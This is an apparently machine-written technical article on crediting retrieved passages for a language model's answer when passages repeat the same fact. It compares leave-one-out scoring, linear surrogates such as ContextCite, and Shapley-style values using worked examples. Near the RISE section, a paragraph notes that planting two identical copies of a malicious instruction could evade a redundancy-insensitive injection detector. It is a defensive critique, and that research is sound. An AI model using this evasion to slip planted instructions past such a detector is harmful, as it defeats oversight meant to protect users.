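# How to credit retrieved passages that repeat the same fact in a language model's answer

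## What does it mean to credit a passage for a model's answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents found by a search as well as what it learned in training. A *retriever* searches a collection (web pages, company files, court records) for texts relevant to the question, and a *generator*, the language model, writes an answer from the question and those texts. AI search services such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overview often work this way. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, built a small RAG system from Amazon reviews. An embedding model turns each review of a product into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, the retriever picks the eight reviews whose numbers are closest to those of the question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarises the eight and cites them by number.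 Below, *passage* means a retrieved text, and *context* means everything the generator receives.

An engineer tracing a mistake wants to know which passage an answer came from, and so does a publisher who expects to be paid when its passage is used. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this task *context attribution* in *ContextCite*. The task is to score each part of the context by how responsible it was for a particular statement in the answer. The parts can be any size from a word to a document. *ContextCite* mostly scores sentences, but here the unit is the passage. A common way to score a passage is to remove it and see how the answer changes. This method has trouble when another passage contains the same fact, because removing only one of them may change the answer very little.

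### Removing passages and measuring again

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In context attribution, the model first answers the question with all the passages present, and that answer stays fixed. An *ablation* then removes one or more passages from the context, and the model recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer without writing anything new. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) holds the output fixed so that results can be compared across sets of documents. If the model wrote a new answer for each set, the wording would differ and there would be no single quantity to compare.

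Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the resulting *value function* as

$$v(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(r_t \mid Q, S, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $S$ is the set of passages left in the context, and $r_1,\dots,r_T$ are the tokens of the original answer. So $v(S)$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability. It is zero for an answer that the model is certain to give and negative otherwise, and a difference between two values of $v$ corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. If the original answer has probability 0.8 with every passage present and 0.1 after an ablation, $v$ falls from −0.22 to −2.30, a drop of 2.08, which is the logarithm of eight. To credit one sentence of a longer answer, add up only that sentence's tokens and leave the earlier part of the answer in place.

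Scoring methods differ in which ablations they run and in how they combine the results. The *leave-one-out score* is the drop in $v$ when one passage is removed from the full context. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) aims to compute this score with less computation. A *linear surrogate* gives each passage a weight and predicts $v$ by adding up the weights of the passages present.

All of them share a weakness because $v$ tracks the probability of one exact string, not the answer's meaning. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, use the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". Removing a source might change this to "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing, or to "At least 3,000 kilometers", which doesn't. A measure built on probabilities can register a large change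 in both cases. Their example concerns training data, where the comparison is with a model that never trained on the source, but the point also applies to passages. Keeping the answer fixed also affects how the drop in probability is spread across it. When a name occurs twice, the second occurrence is usually easy to predict whatever passages remain, so most of the drop falls on the first.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan instead had GPT-4o write a fresh summary for every subset of the eight reviews, then grade each summary from 0 to 10 for how much relevant information it covered. Eight reviews have 255 non-empty subsets, and the exercise cost about $1.30 per question. This method doesn't require token probabilities, which outside auditors often can't access. But a grade measures how good an answer the model can give from the passages in $S$, whereas the log-probability measures how likely the model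 is to produce the answer it actually gave, right or wrong. A passage that misled the model into an error can therefore get a high score from log-probabilities and a low or even negative one from a judge that checks accuracy.

### Support and reliance

Ablation tests *reliance*, which is whether the model's answer depended on the passage. *Support* is whether the passage's text backs the claim. Worledge and colleagues introduced the terms that much of the literature now uses for this distinction. *Corroborative* attribution means finding sources that support a statement, and *contributive* attribution means finding sources that caused the model to make it. Under their definition, a source corroborates a statement if, for instance, it contains the statement word for word, contains a paraphrase of it, or logically implies it. Their definition of contributive attribution covered only training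 documents, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the model's context.

A passage can influence an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a fact in the context and states something false. A search for support would find nothing in the context that backs the statement, but an ablation would identify the misread passage. A passage can also support an answer that the model would have given without any passages, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

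Support and reliance differ more when passages repeat the same fact. Support is a relation between a text and a claim, and it doesn't involve the model. Worledge and colleagues observe that if a different model had produced the same output, the same sources would still corroborate it. Adding a second copy of a passage doesn't change the support from the first, but it can change how much the answer relies on the first, because what the answer loses when a passage is removed depends on what else remains in the context. A citation check that compares a cited passage with the claim therefore tests support and doesn't establish whether the answer relied on the passage.

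### How the same fact arrives more than once

An invented fact can serve as an example: the Pellin Bridge, in the country of Orvane, opened in 1931. A collection of texts about Orvane could repeat this fact in several ways. *Exact duplicates* are identical character for character, as when the same encyclopedia page is indexed twice. A *paraphrase* restates one text in other words and adds no information. *Syndicated copies* appear when several newspapers print the same agency article about the bridge's anniversary, perhaps under different headlines and with a paragraph missing. *Independent reports* do not derive from a common text. For example, a clerk recorded the opening in the county register, and an engineer who was there that day wrote about it in her diary.

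Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, made a similar distinction in an experiment. They gave models up to five documents on the same fact. These were either exact copies of one document, a language model's rewordings of it, or separate documents from different genres (news, blogs, encyclopedia entries and so on). All the facts concerned fictional events so that a correct answer had to come from the documents and not from training, which is also why the Pellin Bridge is fictional. With no documents, the models answered only 1 to 3 percent of the questions correctly.

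Retrievers tend to return such passages together because, as Ross and colleagues note, a retriever typically scores each document on its own against the question, while the generator receives the whole set. Two texts that express the same thing get nearly the same score, so if one is retrieved, the other probably is too. Some systems, but not all, add a step that lowers a text's score if it resembles those already selected. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, lists other ways exact duplicates enter the retrieved set. A system that merges the results of a keyword search and an embedding search can pick up the same entry from both. Web collections contain mirrored and syndicated text. An index that draws on several sources may hold one document under two identifiers.

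The amount of repetition depends heavily on the collection and on what counts as repetition. Schelpe, whose company sells deduplication software, claims that 15 retrieved chunks are frequently only five distinct ones, but the measurements in the same paper vary widely. Removing exact duplicates from 22.2 million passages in standard academic test collections reduced the text by 0.16 percent. In a much smaller collection that Schelpe built to resemble company archives, with successive revisions of the same articles, it reduced the text by 24 percent.

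Counting repeated facts instead of identical text can give much larger figures. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, used a language model to split passages into single facts and check whether each fact also appeared in a different passage. This was true of 63.2 percent of the facts in the annual reports that American companies file with the securities regulator, 49.7 percent in patents, 25.1 percent in federal statutes and 1.4 percent in general Wikipedia articles. These percentages describe whole collections and depend on the model's judgment of which facts are equivalent, so they don't show how many repeats a given question will retrieve. They do suggest that repeated facts will come up rarely when an attribution method is tested only on Wikipedia, but constantly when it is used on financial filings.

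### Two small examples

The bridge supplies two cases simple enough to calculate by hand. In the *either-or example* the question is "When did the Pellin Bridge open?", the model answers "1931", and the context holds three passages:

- A: "The Pellin Bridge opened in 1931."
- B: "The Pellin Bridge has carried traffic since its opening in 1931."
- D: "Orvane exports mostly tin and smoked eel."

Either A or B is enough for the answer, and D is irrelevant. So $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains A or B, and 0 otherwise. We call passages like A and B *redundant passages* or *substitutes* because any one of them is enough for the same part of the answer.

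In the *two-step example* the question is "When did the longest bridge in Orvane open?" The answer is again "1931", and the context holds A and B as before, together with a new passage in place of D:

- C: "The longest bridge in Orvane is the Pellin Bridge."

Now the model needs C to identify the bridge and needs A or B for the date, so $v(S)$ is 1 only if $S$ contains C and at least one of A and B. If B were absent, A and C would be *jointly necessary passages*: they support the answer only together. The values for every possible set of passages are these:

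| Either-or: passages present | v | Two-step: passages present | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | none | 0 |
| A | 1 | A | 0 |
| B | 1 | B | 0 |
| D | 0 | C | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | A, B | 0 |
| A, D | 1 | A, C | 1 |
| B, D | 1 | B, C | 1 |
| A, B, D | 1 | A, B, C | 1 |

The zeros and ones are rescaled log-probabilities, where 0 is the value with no passages and 1 is the value with all of them.

The values in the table don't depend on where A and B came from. In the either-or example, the pair is worth 1, the same as A alone, whether A and B are two versions of one press release or two independent reports. For a second independent report to add value, the value function would have to be different. *MaxShapley* (2025), which presents a method for dividing credit among the sources of an AI search answer, leaves such a "corroboration-aware" function to future work.

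In practice, $v$ is noisy and can take intermediate values. In the two-step example, a model that receives A without C might well guess 1931, since no other year appears in its context, and $v$ would then be between 0 and 1. A and B would also get different scores. Nematov and colleagues gave a model two near-duplicate passages about the traditional greeting in a fictional place, in both orders, and the passage that came first got the higher score each time. They attribute this to position, but the two answers they print also borrow phrasing from whichever passage came first, so part of the gap may come from the sensitivity of $v$ to exact wording. Judge-based values add further randomness. Ye and Yoganarasimhan trace about 53 percent of the variance in their results to the writing of the summaries and 47 percent to the grading, and they averaged four grades per summary to reduce the noise.

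Still, using only zeros and ones for credit probably doesn't oversimplify much for short factual answers. Randl and colleagues found that the models they tested used documents in a nearly binary way, with relevant documents scoring consistently high and irrelevant ones close to zero.

Someone who wants to know what passage A had to do with the answer "1931" may have any of four questions in mind:

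- Was A needed? An archive that has to withdraw the page would want to know whether the answer survives without it. In the either-or example this is a comparison of $v(\{A,B,D\})$ with $v(\{B,D\})$.
- Would A have sufficed? Here the comparison is between $v(\{A\})$ and $v$ with no passages, and it matters to an engineer who wants to send the model less text.
- What share of the credit does A deserve? This is the publisher's question. ProRata, a company that provides attribution for AI search, shares revenue equally with its sources, according to Ye and Yoganarasimhan, and somebody then has to divide the sources' half among them.
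- Does A back the claim? A reader who clicks on a citation usually wants to know this, and no ablation is necessary to find out, only the passage and the claim.

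## Why does removing one copy at a time show no effect?

With $N$ for the set of all passages, the leave-one-out score of passage $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

In the either-or example, $v(N)$ is 1. Removing A leaves B and D, which still have a value of 1, so A scores 0. B also scores 0, because A still supplies the date. The irrelevant D scores 0 too, so the scores don't distinguish A and B, which contain the answer, from D, which doesn't. In the two-step example, A and B again score 0, but C scores 1 because A and B have a value of 0 without it. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the model took "1931" from C, which contains no date.

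If each passage added a fixed amount regardless of which others were present, the scores would sum to the total effect of the context, $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. In the either-or example, the scores sum to 0, but the total effect is 1. In the two-step example, the sum and the total effect are both 1, but only because an overcount and an undercount happen to cancel. Jointly necessary passages each get credit for the whole effect, while substitutes get none. Without B, the answer needs both A and C, so each scores 1 and the sum is 2.

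Retrieved sets contain substitutes often enough for this to matter. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 200 questions from a benchmark that supplies 15 retrieved candidates (texts and images) for each question. In 52 percent of the questions that fitted their scheme, at least two candidates each established the same required fact. A language model made these annotations. Two human reviewers checked a sample and found that the model's errors were mostly missed copies.

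The same researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose fact appeared in more than one place in a long document. They masked parts of the document and asked the questions again. When they masked only the location that the benchmark lists as the evidence, each of the four models still answered between 76 and 94 percent of its questions correctly. When they masked every copy they had found, the range was 20 to 53 percent. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap is large for all four.

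### Why real scores are near zero

With a real model, the score of a duplicated passage usually isn't exactly zero. A second copy may slightly raise the probability the model assigns to the answer, and the answer may use a phrase from one particular copy. The scale used for the score affects how large it looks.

Suppose the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.02 with no copy of the fact, 0.95 with one copy and 0.97 with two. The table shows how much each copy adds to the probability, the log-probability (the scale of $v$) and the *log-odds*, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

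| Scale | First copy adds | Second copy adds | Second copy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.93 | 0.02 | 2.1% |
| Log-probability | 3.86 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| Log-odds | 6.84 | 0.53 | 7.2% |

If the copies are interchangeable, the leave-one-out score of each is the figure in the "second copy" column. Log-probability can't rise above zero, and at a probability of 0.95 it is already −0.05, so a second copy can add at most 0.05. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they rise noticeably when the second copy cuts the probability of any other answer from 5 percent to 3 percent. If the second copy had raised the probability to 0.999, the gain would still be only 0.05 in log-probability but 3.96 in log-odds, more than half of what the first copy added.

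So a cutoff for irrelevance might discard both copies on one scale and keep them on another. But changing the scale doesn't solve the problem. Even in log-odds, the two scores in the table's example sum to 1.06, while the copies together added 7.37.

### The model's memory as a hidden copy

A model that learned a fact in training has another copy of it, which removing text from the context can't delete. A passage can therefore score near zero even if nothing else in the context repeats it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of a programming library. A model that already knows this will give the same answer without the passage.

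They also created the situation deliberately by fine-tuning each model on a collection of documents that supplied half of the passages in the contexts for cybersecurity questions. Three of the four attribution methods they tested, including *AttriBoT*, score a passage by changes in the answer's log-probability. The scores from all three shifted downwards after fine-tuning, although the contexts hadn't changed.

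A score near zero therefore has at least three possible causes. The model may not have used the passage, another passage may repeat the same fact, or the model may have already known it. Two more ablations, one with no passages and one with only this passage, distinguish the simple cases. The entries below show whether the original answer has a low or high probability.

| Why the passage scores zero | No passages | This passage alone | All the others | All passages |
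|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model didn't use it | low | low | high | high |
| Another passage repeats it | low | high | high | high |
| The model already knew the fact | high | high | high | high |

Trinh and colleagues use the same four conditions, with accuracy in place of probability, to assess the passages that a method ranks highest. They compute two ratios:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{\text{alone}-\text{none}}{\text{all}-\text{none}},\qquad \text{removal impact}=\frac{\text{all}-\text{others}}{\text{all}-\text{none}}$$

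Passage A in the either-or example has a utility of 1 and a removal impact of 0, while passage C in the two-step example has a utility of 0 and a removal impact of 1. In a test of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3 before fine-tuning, the passage that *AttriBoT* ranked first recovered 56 percent of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing it lost only 7 percent of that gain. This would be expected if the other passages carried much of the same information. If the model already knew the answers without the passages, the gain from the full context would be close to zero, and percentages of it would mean little.

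Testing a passage alone fails when the answer takes more than one step. In the two-step example, A alone is worth 0 because it doesn't identify which bridge the question is about, so A has the same row in the table as an unused passage. Removing the suspected copy, B, and then testing A again avoids this problem, and A now scores $v(\{A,C\})-v(\{C\})=1$. To be sure that a passage is unused, one would have to test it with every subset of the other passages, which takes 128 comparisons for a context of eight. It is sensible to start by removing the passages whose text resembles the one being tested.

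The test with no passages is uncertain because a model may fail to recall a fact under one wording of a question but recall it under another. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) use three prompt formats to check whether a model can recall a name without the passage, and they treat the result only as a working proxy for memory. When Yuan and colleagues masked every known copy, some answers survived. Those answers may have come from memory, a copy that the annotation missed, or a good guess.

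A correct answer in the no-passages test shows that the model can answer from memory, but not that it did so when the passage was there. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests this by replacing a value, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asking the question again. If the model gives the false value, it relied on the passages, and if it gives the original, it relied on memory. Repetition among the passages doesn't interfere with this test as long as the edit reaches every copy. An early version of the procedure changed the passages but not their titles. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rate of answers from memory, so the model had often taken the original date from a title.

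With the correction, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the testable claims came from memory, depending on the model. The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6 percent when the date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. The test measures whether the answer follows the passages or the model's memory when the two conflict, and a model may not use an absurd date from a passage it would otherwise have relied on.

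Abbas and colleagues then checked whether leave-one-out scores could identify the answers that came from memory. Across six models, the AUROC ranged from 0.541 to 0.667. This is the chance that the scores correctly order a randomly chosen answer from memory and a randomly chosen answer from the context, and guessing would give 0.5. Weak separation is to be expected, because a passage's score is small both when the model already knew the fact and when it relied on the context but another passage repeated the fact. Trinh and colleagues got a similar result when they adapted four attribution methods to label each passage as already known or new to the model. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

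### Faster methods compute the same score

Exact leave-one-out scoring runs the model once on the full context and once more for each passage, which is slow for long contexts. *AttriBoT* speeds this up by reusing computation on text that two runs share, substituting a smaller model from the same family, and removing whole paragraphs first, then testing sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. Together, these shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues judge each shortcut by whether it finds the same high-scoring passages as exact leave-one-out on the large model. A shortcut that matched the exact scores perfectly would also give both copies zero whenever the exact method does.

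The hierarchical step can add another problem. It assumes that the drop from removing a paragraph is about the sum of the drops from removing its sentences one by one. The two had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. But if A and B were sentences in the same paragraph, removing the paragraph would produce a drop of 1, while the drops from removing each sentence would sum to 0. The high correlation may partly reflect the test material, since Cho and Lee found few repeated facts in general Wikipedia articles. If A and B are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs look unimportant in the first round. If the method happens to keep A's paragraph and discards B's, A will score 1 in the shortened context. A tiny difference in wording could determine which paragraph is kept.

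In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) remove passages gradually by reducing how much the model attends to them. Each passage has a removal level $w_i$ from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully removed). They estimate how the answer's log-probability changes with these levels by varying them in random directions around the full context. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, they need on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ model evaluations, regardless of the number of passages. This guarantee holds if the response is *stable*, meaning roughly that its higher-order terms shrink fast enough. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do substantially better.

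What they estimate is still the effect of turning one dial while the rest stay at 0. For the either-or example a simple response function is

$$\phi(w_A,w_B)=1-w_Aw_B$$

which falls to 0 only when both dials are at 1. If $w_B$ is 0, the product is 0 wherever $w_A$ stands, so turning A's dial alone does nothing. The dependence on the date is entirely in a term that multiplies two different dials, and leave-one-out values don't include such terms. Their experiment doesn't test this case, because only one of its 12 passages contains the answer.

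### When zero is the right score

Leave-one-out still correctly shows that the answer will survive if the archive has to withdraw passage A. It tests what Yuan and colleagues call *region necessity*, which they distinguish from *fact dependence*, or whether the answer changes when every instance of the fact is removed. They accept that a single region can be unnecessary, but it doesn't follow that the answer didn't depend on the document or that a citation to the region is invalid. They also point out that masking A, B or both can't reveal which of the two the model read.

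Passages that each score zero can't safely be deleted together. Either A or B can be removed without losing the date, but an engineer who shortens a prompt by deleting every passage with a score of zero would remove both. Deleting one passage at a time and rescoring the rest avoids this, because B's score rises to 1 once A is gone.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, go further and argue that a passage *should* get no credit for information available elsewhere in the context. Their main worry is a false impression of agreement: credit for every repetition makes one source look like several. Their method, RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), scores each passage by *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much a passage helps to predict the model's output once all the other passages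 are known. With $X_i$ for the passage, $X_{-i}$ for the others and $Y$ for the output,

$$\Delta_i=I(Y;X_i\mid X_{-i})=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Y\mid X_i,X_{-i})}{p(Y\mid X_{-i})}\right]$$

and the RISE score is the passage's share of the total, $\Delta_i/(\sum_j\Delta_j+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The expression in brackets closely resembles a leave-one-out score, and in one of the paper's tests RISE and leave-one-out have identical results. The definition differs in two ways, however. It averages over a population of prompts in which the passages vary, and its denominator treats passage $i$ as unknown instead of deleting it.

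Under the paper's Lemma 1, a passage scores zero if the output is independent of it once the other passages are known. This follows directly from the definition. Corollary 1 applies the lemma to exact duplicates. Each copy is fully predictable from the other, so both score zero. Under Proposition 1, adding a redundant passage does not change any original passage's score. A passage is redundant here if it adds no information about the output once the original passages are known.

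Corollary 1 and Proposition 1 appear to contradict each other. Suppose that, across a population of prompts, passage A gives one of two equally likely years, the model repeats that year, and passage D is about something else. A provides one bit of information and D none, so A's RISE score is 1. If we add A′, an exact copy of A, it provides nothing beyond A, so it meets the condition in Proposition 1 and A should still score 1. But by Corollary 1, A and A′ both score 0.

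Copying one passage can also change the scores of others. Suppose the answer also includes the length of the bridge, which only passage E gives and which is likewise one of two equally likely values. A and E then score one half each. Copying A lowers A's score to 0 and raises E's to 1, although E itself has not changed. The proposition would hold under the stronger condition that, given the other passages, the new passage is independent of the output and the original passage taken together. Unrelated text meets this condition, but a copy of a passage that had a positive score does not.

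The story that introduces the method has the same problem. Someone asks the way to a café. Adviser A says to walk two blocks and turn left, adviser B repeats this, adviser C says to turn right, and the person turns left. According to Sengupta and colleagues, a good explanation mainly credits A and gives B almost nothing. But A and B gave the same directions, and RISE's formula doesn't depend on who spoke first. If B is redundant given A, then A is equally redundant given B, and both should get zero. Crediting mainly A fits a different score, which adds the advisers in order and credits each for what is new, so it would favour B if B had spoken first.

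The choice matters for one of the paper's proposed uses, detecting malicious instructions that an attacker has planted in a retrieved text. Sengupta and colleagues worry that other methods will give such an instruction more credit if it appears repeatedly. But under Corollary 1, an attacker can avoid detection simply by planting two identical copies. Each copy then scores zero, while a single copy that changes the output would get a positive score.

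## What does a linear surrogate report when a fact is repeated?

Unlike leave-one-out scoring, a linear surrogate is fitted to ablations that remove many passages at once, and some of these remove both A and B. The copies therefore get some credit. The amount depends on the number of copies, how often the ablations remove each passage and, when there are few ablations, which ones happen to be sampled.

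### How ContextCite computes its scores

*ContextCite*, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is a linear surrogate. It has five steps:

1. Take an answer, or one statement in it, and split the context into parts (usually sentences).
2. For each ablation, toss a fair coin for every part and remove the parts that land tails. Every subset of the context is then equally likely.
3. Measure the original answer's probability after each ablation and convert it to log-odds, which, like a weighted sum, can take any value.
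4. Fit a constant plus one weight for each part present, so that the total predicts the log-odds. The fit uses *LASSO*, a version of least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Report each part's weight as its score.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of ablations. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Across three sets of questions and summaries, scores from 32 ablations consistently matched or beat those from attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a result from statistics to explain why so few are enough. If only $s$ of $d$ parts matter, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to $s\log d$, so a long context needs few extra ablations as long as few of its sentences matter.

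However, their evidence that few sentences matter doesn't account for repeated facts. They count a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changes the answer's probability by at least a factor of two. If five sentences state the same decisive fact, none of them counts as relevant, because removing one leaves the other four.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that a weighted sum may stop working when many parts contain the same information, because the answer would change only when all of them are missing. They advise leaving a few ablations out of the fit and checking how well the weights predict their effects.

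In one of *ContextCite*'s examples, Llama-3-8B summarised a news article in which three sentences report the arrest of a betting company's director. For the summary's sentence about the arrest, those three sentences scored 34.3, 19.1 and 10.8. The highest score went to the one that also gives the director's name and the airport where police arrested him. Because the three sentences differ in detail, their scores can't show how *ContextCite* treats fully interchangeable sentences, but we can calculate that exactly.

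### The weight of one copy among several

Suppose that $k$ passages each suffice for the answer, all other passages are irrelevant, and each ablation keeps every passage independently with probability $p$. With very many ablations and no LASSO penalty, the least-squares weight of a passage is the average of $v$ when the passage is present minus the average when it is absent. The fit doesn't need to adjust for the other passages, because the presence of one passage is uncorrelated with the presence of any other.

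When a given copy is present, $v$ is 1. When it is absent, $v$ is 0 only if the other $k-1$ copies are absent too, which has probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$. The weight is therefore

$$w = 1-\left[1-(1-p)^{k-1}\right]=(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With fair coins, each copy gets 1/2 when there are two copies, 1/4 when there are three and 1/16 when there are five. This is also the copy's Banzhaf value, which is its average added value over all subsets of the other passages. A copy adds 1 to a subset that contains no other copy and 0 to any other subset, and with $k$ copies, a fraction $(1/2)^{k-1}$ of subsets contain no other copy. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves that a least-squares fit over all subsets returns the Banzhaf values for any value function. So *ContextCite* estimates Banzhaf values of the log-odds, apart from the effect of the penalty.

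Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, solve the problem for other values of $p$, including a different one for each passage. They show that a passage's weight is the rate at which the average of $v$ rises as that passage becomes more likely to stay. For the either-or example, that average is

$$1-(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

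and it rises with $p_A$ at the rate $1-p_B$. This is the function with two dials, $1-w_Aw_B$, with each removal level replaced by a probability of removal. Leave-one-out measures its slope where both passages are certain to stay, and the slope there is 0. *ContextCite* measures it halfway down, where the slope is 1/2.

| Copies | Keep 10% | Keep 50% | Keep 90% | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
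| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |

As $p$ approaches 1, the weights approach the leave-one-out scores. As $p$ approaches 0, most ablations that contain one copy contain no others, so each copy gets nearly full credit, as if it had been tested alone. The designer chooses $p$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that *datamodels*, a closely related method for crediting training examples, also removes examples at a fixed rate, which doesn't have to be one half. No single value of $p$ makes the copies' weights sum to the total effect of 1 for every number of copies. The value would have to be 0.5 for two copies, 0.42 for three and 0.33 for five.

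The last column of the table comes from KernelSHAP, which also fits a weighted sum but counts some ablations more heavily than others. An ablation that keeps $m$ of $d$ passages has the weight

$$\pi(m)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{m}\,m\,(d-m)}$$

With eight passages in the context, an ablation that keeps one or seven of them counts 20 times as much in the fit as one that keeps four. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full contexts, so in practice the fit must match both exactly. The surrogate's weights must then sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, which is 1 here. The irrelevant passages get zero and the $k$ interchangeable copies share the total equally, so each copy gets $1/k$. This is the Shapley value, and Marichal and Mathonet credit Charnes and colleagues with first deriving it from a weighted fit of this kind.

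Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings and found that equal weighting identified more influential sentences, particularly with few ablations. This supports using equal weighting to find important text, but the comparison didn't isolate repeated facts, so it doesn't show how to divide credit between copies.

A linear surrogate can be a large improvement on leave-one-out. In the earlier log-odds example, the first copy added 6.84 and the second added 0.53, so leave-one-out gives each copy 0.53. A surrogate fitted by keeping or dropping each passage on a fair coin flip gives each copy the average of the two figures, 3.68. In the two-step example, where leave-one-out gave all the credit to C, the surrogate's weights are 3/4 for C and 1/4 each for A and B.

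But each copy's weight quickly becomes small as the number of copies grows. A passage that scores 1/16 could be one of five copies of a fact that the answer depends on entirely, or it could just make the model slightly more likely to use a particular wording, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### How well the weighted sum fits

In the either-or example, $v$ averages 3/4 over all ablations. With weights of 1/2 for A and B, the constant has to be 1/4 for the predictions to have the same average. The fit then makes an error of 0.25 in every case:

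| Copies present | Prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 |
| One | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both | 1.25 | 1 |

With two copies, the weights predict that removing one from the full context reduces the effect by half, but removing it changes nothing. They correctly predict the loss from removing both, but only because the surrogate's error is the same with both copies present as with both removed, so the errors cancel. If all copies are removed, the weights predict a loss of 0.75 with three copies and only 0.31 with five, although the true loss is always 1.

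Quite different games can also produce the same weights. If A and B each contributed half of the effect independently, $v$ would be 0 with neither, 0.5 with one and 1 with both, and each would get a weight of 1/2. If they were jointly necessary, $v$ would be 1 with both and 0 otherwise. Each would again get 1/2, because each passage adds 1 in the half of ablations that include the other. The three games differ in the constant (1/4 for substitutes, 0 for independent contributions and −1/4 for jointly necessary passages) and in the errors, but a list of scores normally includes neither.

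The errors can at least serve as a warning. With fair coins and $k$ copies, $v$ is 0 with probability $2^{-k}$, so its variance is $2^{-k}(1-2^{-k})$. Each copy's weight is $2^{-(k-1)}$ and a coin toss has a variance of 1/4, so each copy contributes $2^{-2(k-1)}/4=2^{-2k}$ to the variance of the predictions. The share of the variance that the fit explains is therefore

$$R^2=\frac{k\,2^{-2k}}{2^{-k}(1-2^{-k})}=\frac{k}{2^k-1}$$

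Least squares maximises this share, so no other weighted sum could do better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest a related measure for the check on held-out ablations, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values. The table gives both measures for a perfectly estimated fit.

| Copies | Weight of each | Variance explained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 67% | 0.82 |
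| 3 | 1/4 | 43% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 16% | 0.31 |

The check works best for a moderate number of copies. With two copies, a correlation of 0.82 could easily pass for a good fit, even though the weights give the wrong effect for removing either copy alone. With five, the correlation is plainly poor, but a small held-out set probably won't reveal it. Ten held-out ablations have a 73 percent chance of never removing all five copies, in which case the answer survives every ablation and there is no variation to predict.

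A plot of predicted against actual log-odds can show more than their correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made one for a statement about the weather in Antarctica that depended on two sentences. The points fall into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two sentences, and removing both lowers the log-odds by about as much as the two separate removals combined. If the two sentences instead repeated one fact, the actual log-odds would have two levels, and the lower level would appear only when both sentences were removed.

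### How credit scatters with few ablations

So far the weights have come from a fit to very many ablations. With 32 ablations and two copies, this makes little difference, because about eight of the 32 will remove both. With five copies, each ablation has only a 1 in 32 chance of removing them all. The chance that this never happens in the whole run is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{32}\right)^{32}\approx 0.36$$

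In 36 percent of runs, the answer keeps its high probability in every ablation, and the five passages it depends on appear to have no effect. With a real model, the log-odds still vary a little from one ablation to the next, for example because one passage shares some of the answer's phrasing. These small changes are the only variation to fit in such a run, so the highest scores go to whatever caused them, which may be irrelevant passages.

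In another 37 percent of runs, exactly one ablation removes all five copies, and that ablation largely determines every score. Suppose there are also 15 irrelevant passages. About half of them will also be missing from that ablation by chance. If a passage is absent from that ablation and from 15 other ablations, the average of $v$ is 1 when the passage is present and 15/16 when it is absent, a difference of 1/16. The difference is the same whether the passage is a copy or one of the seven or eight irrelevant passages also missing from that ablation. The other irrelevant passages get about −1/16. A full regression adjusts these figures for chance correlations between the coin tosses that decide which passages are removed, but with so few ablations the adjustment is mostly noise.

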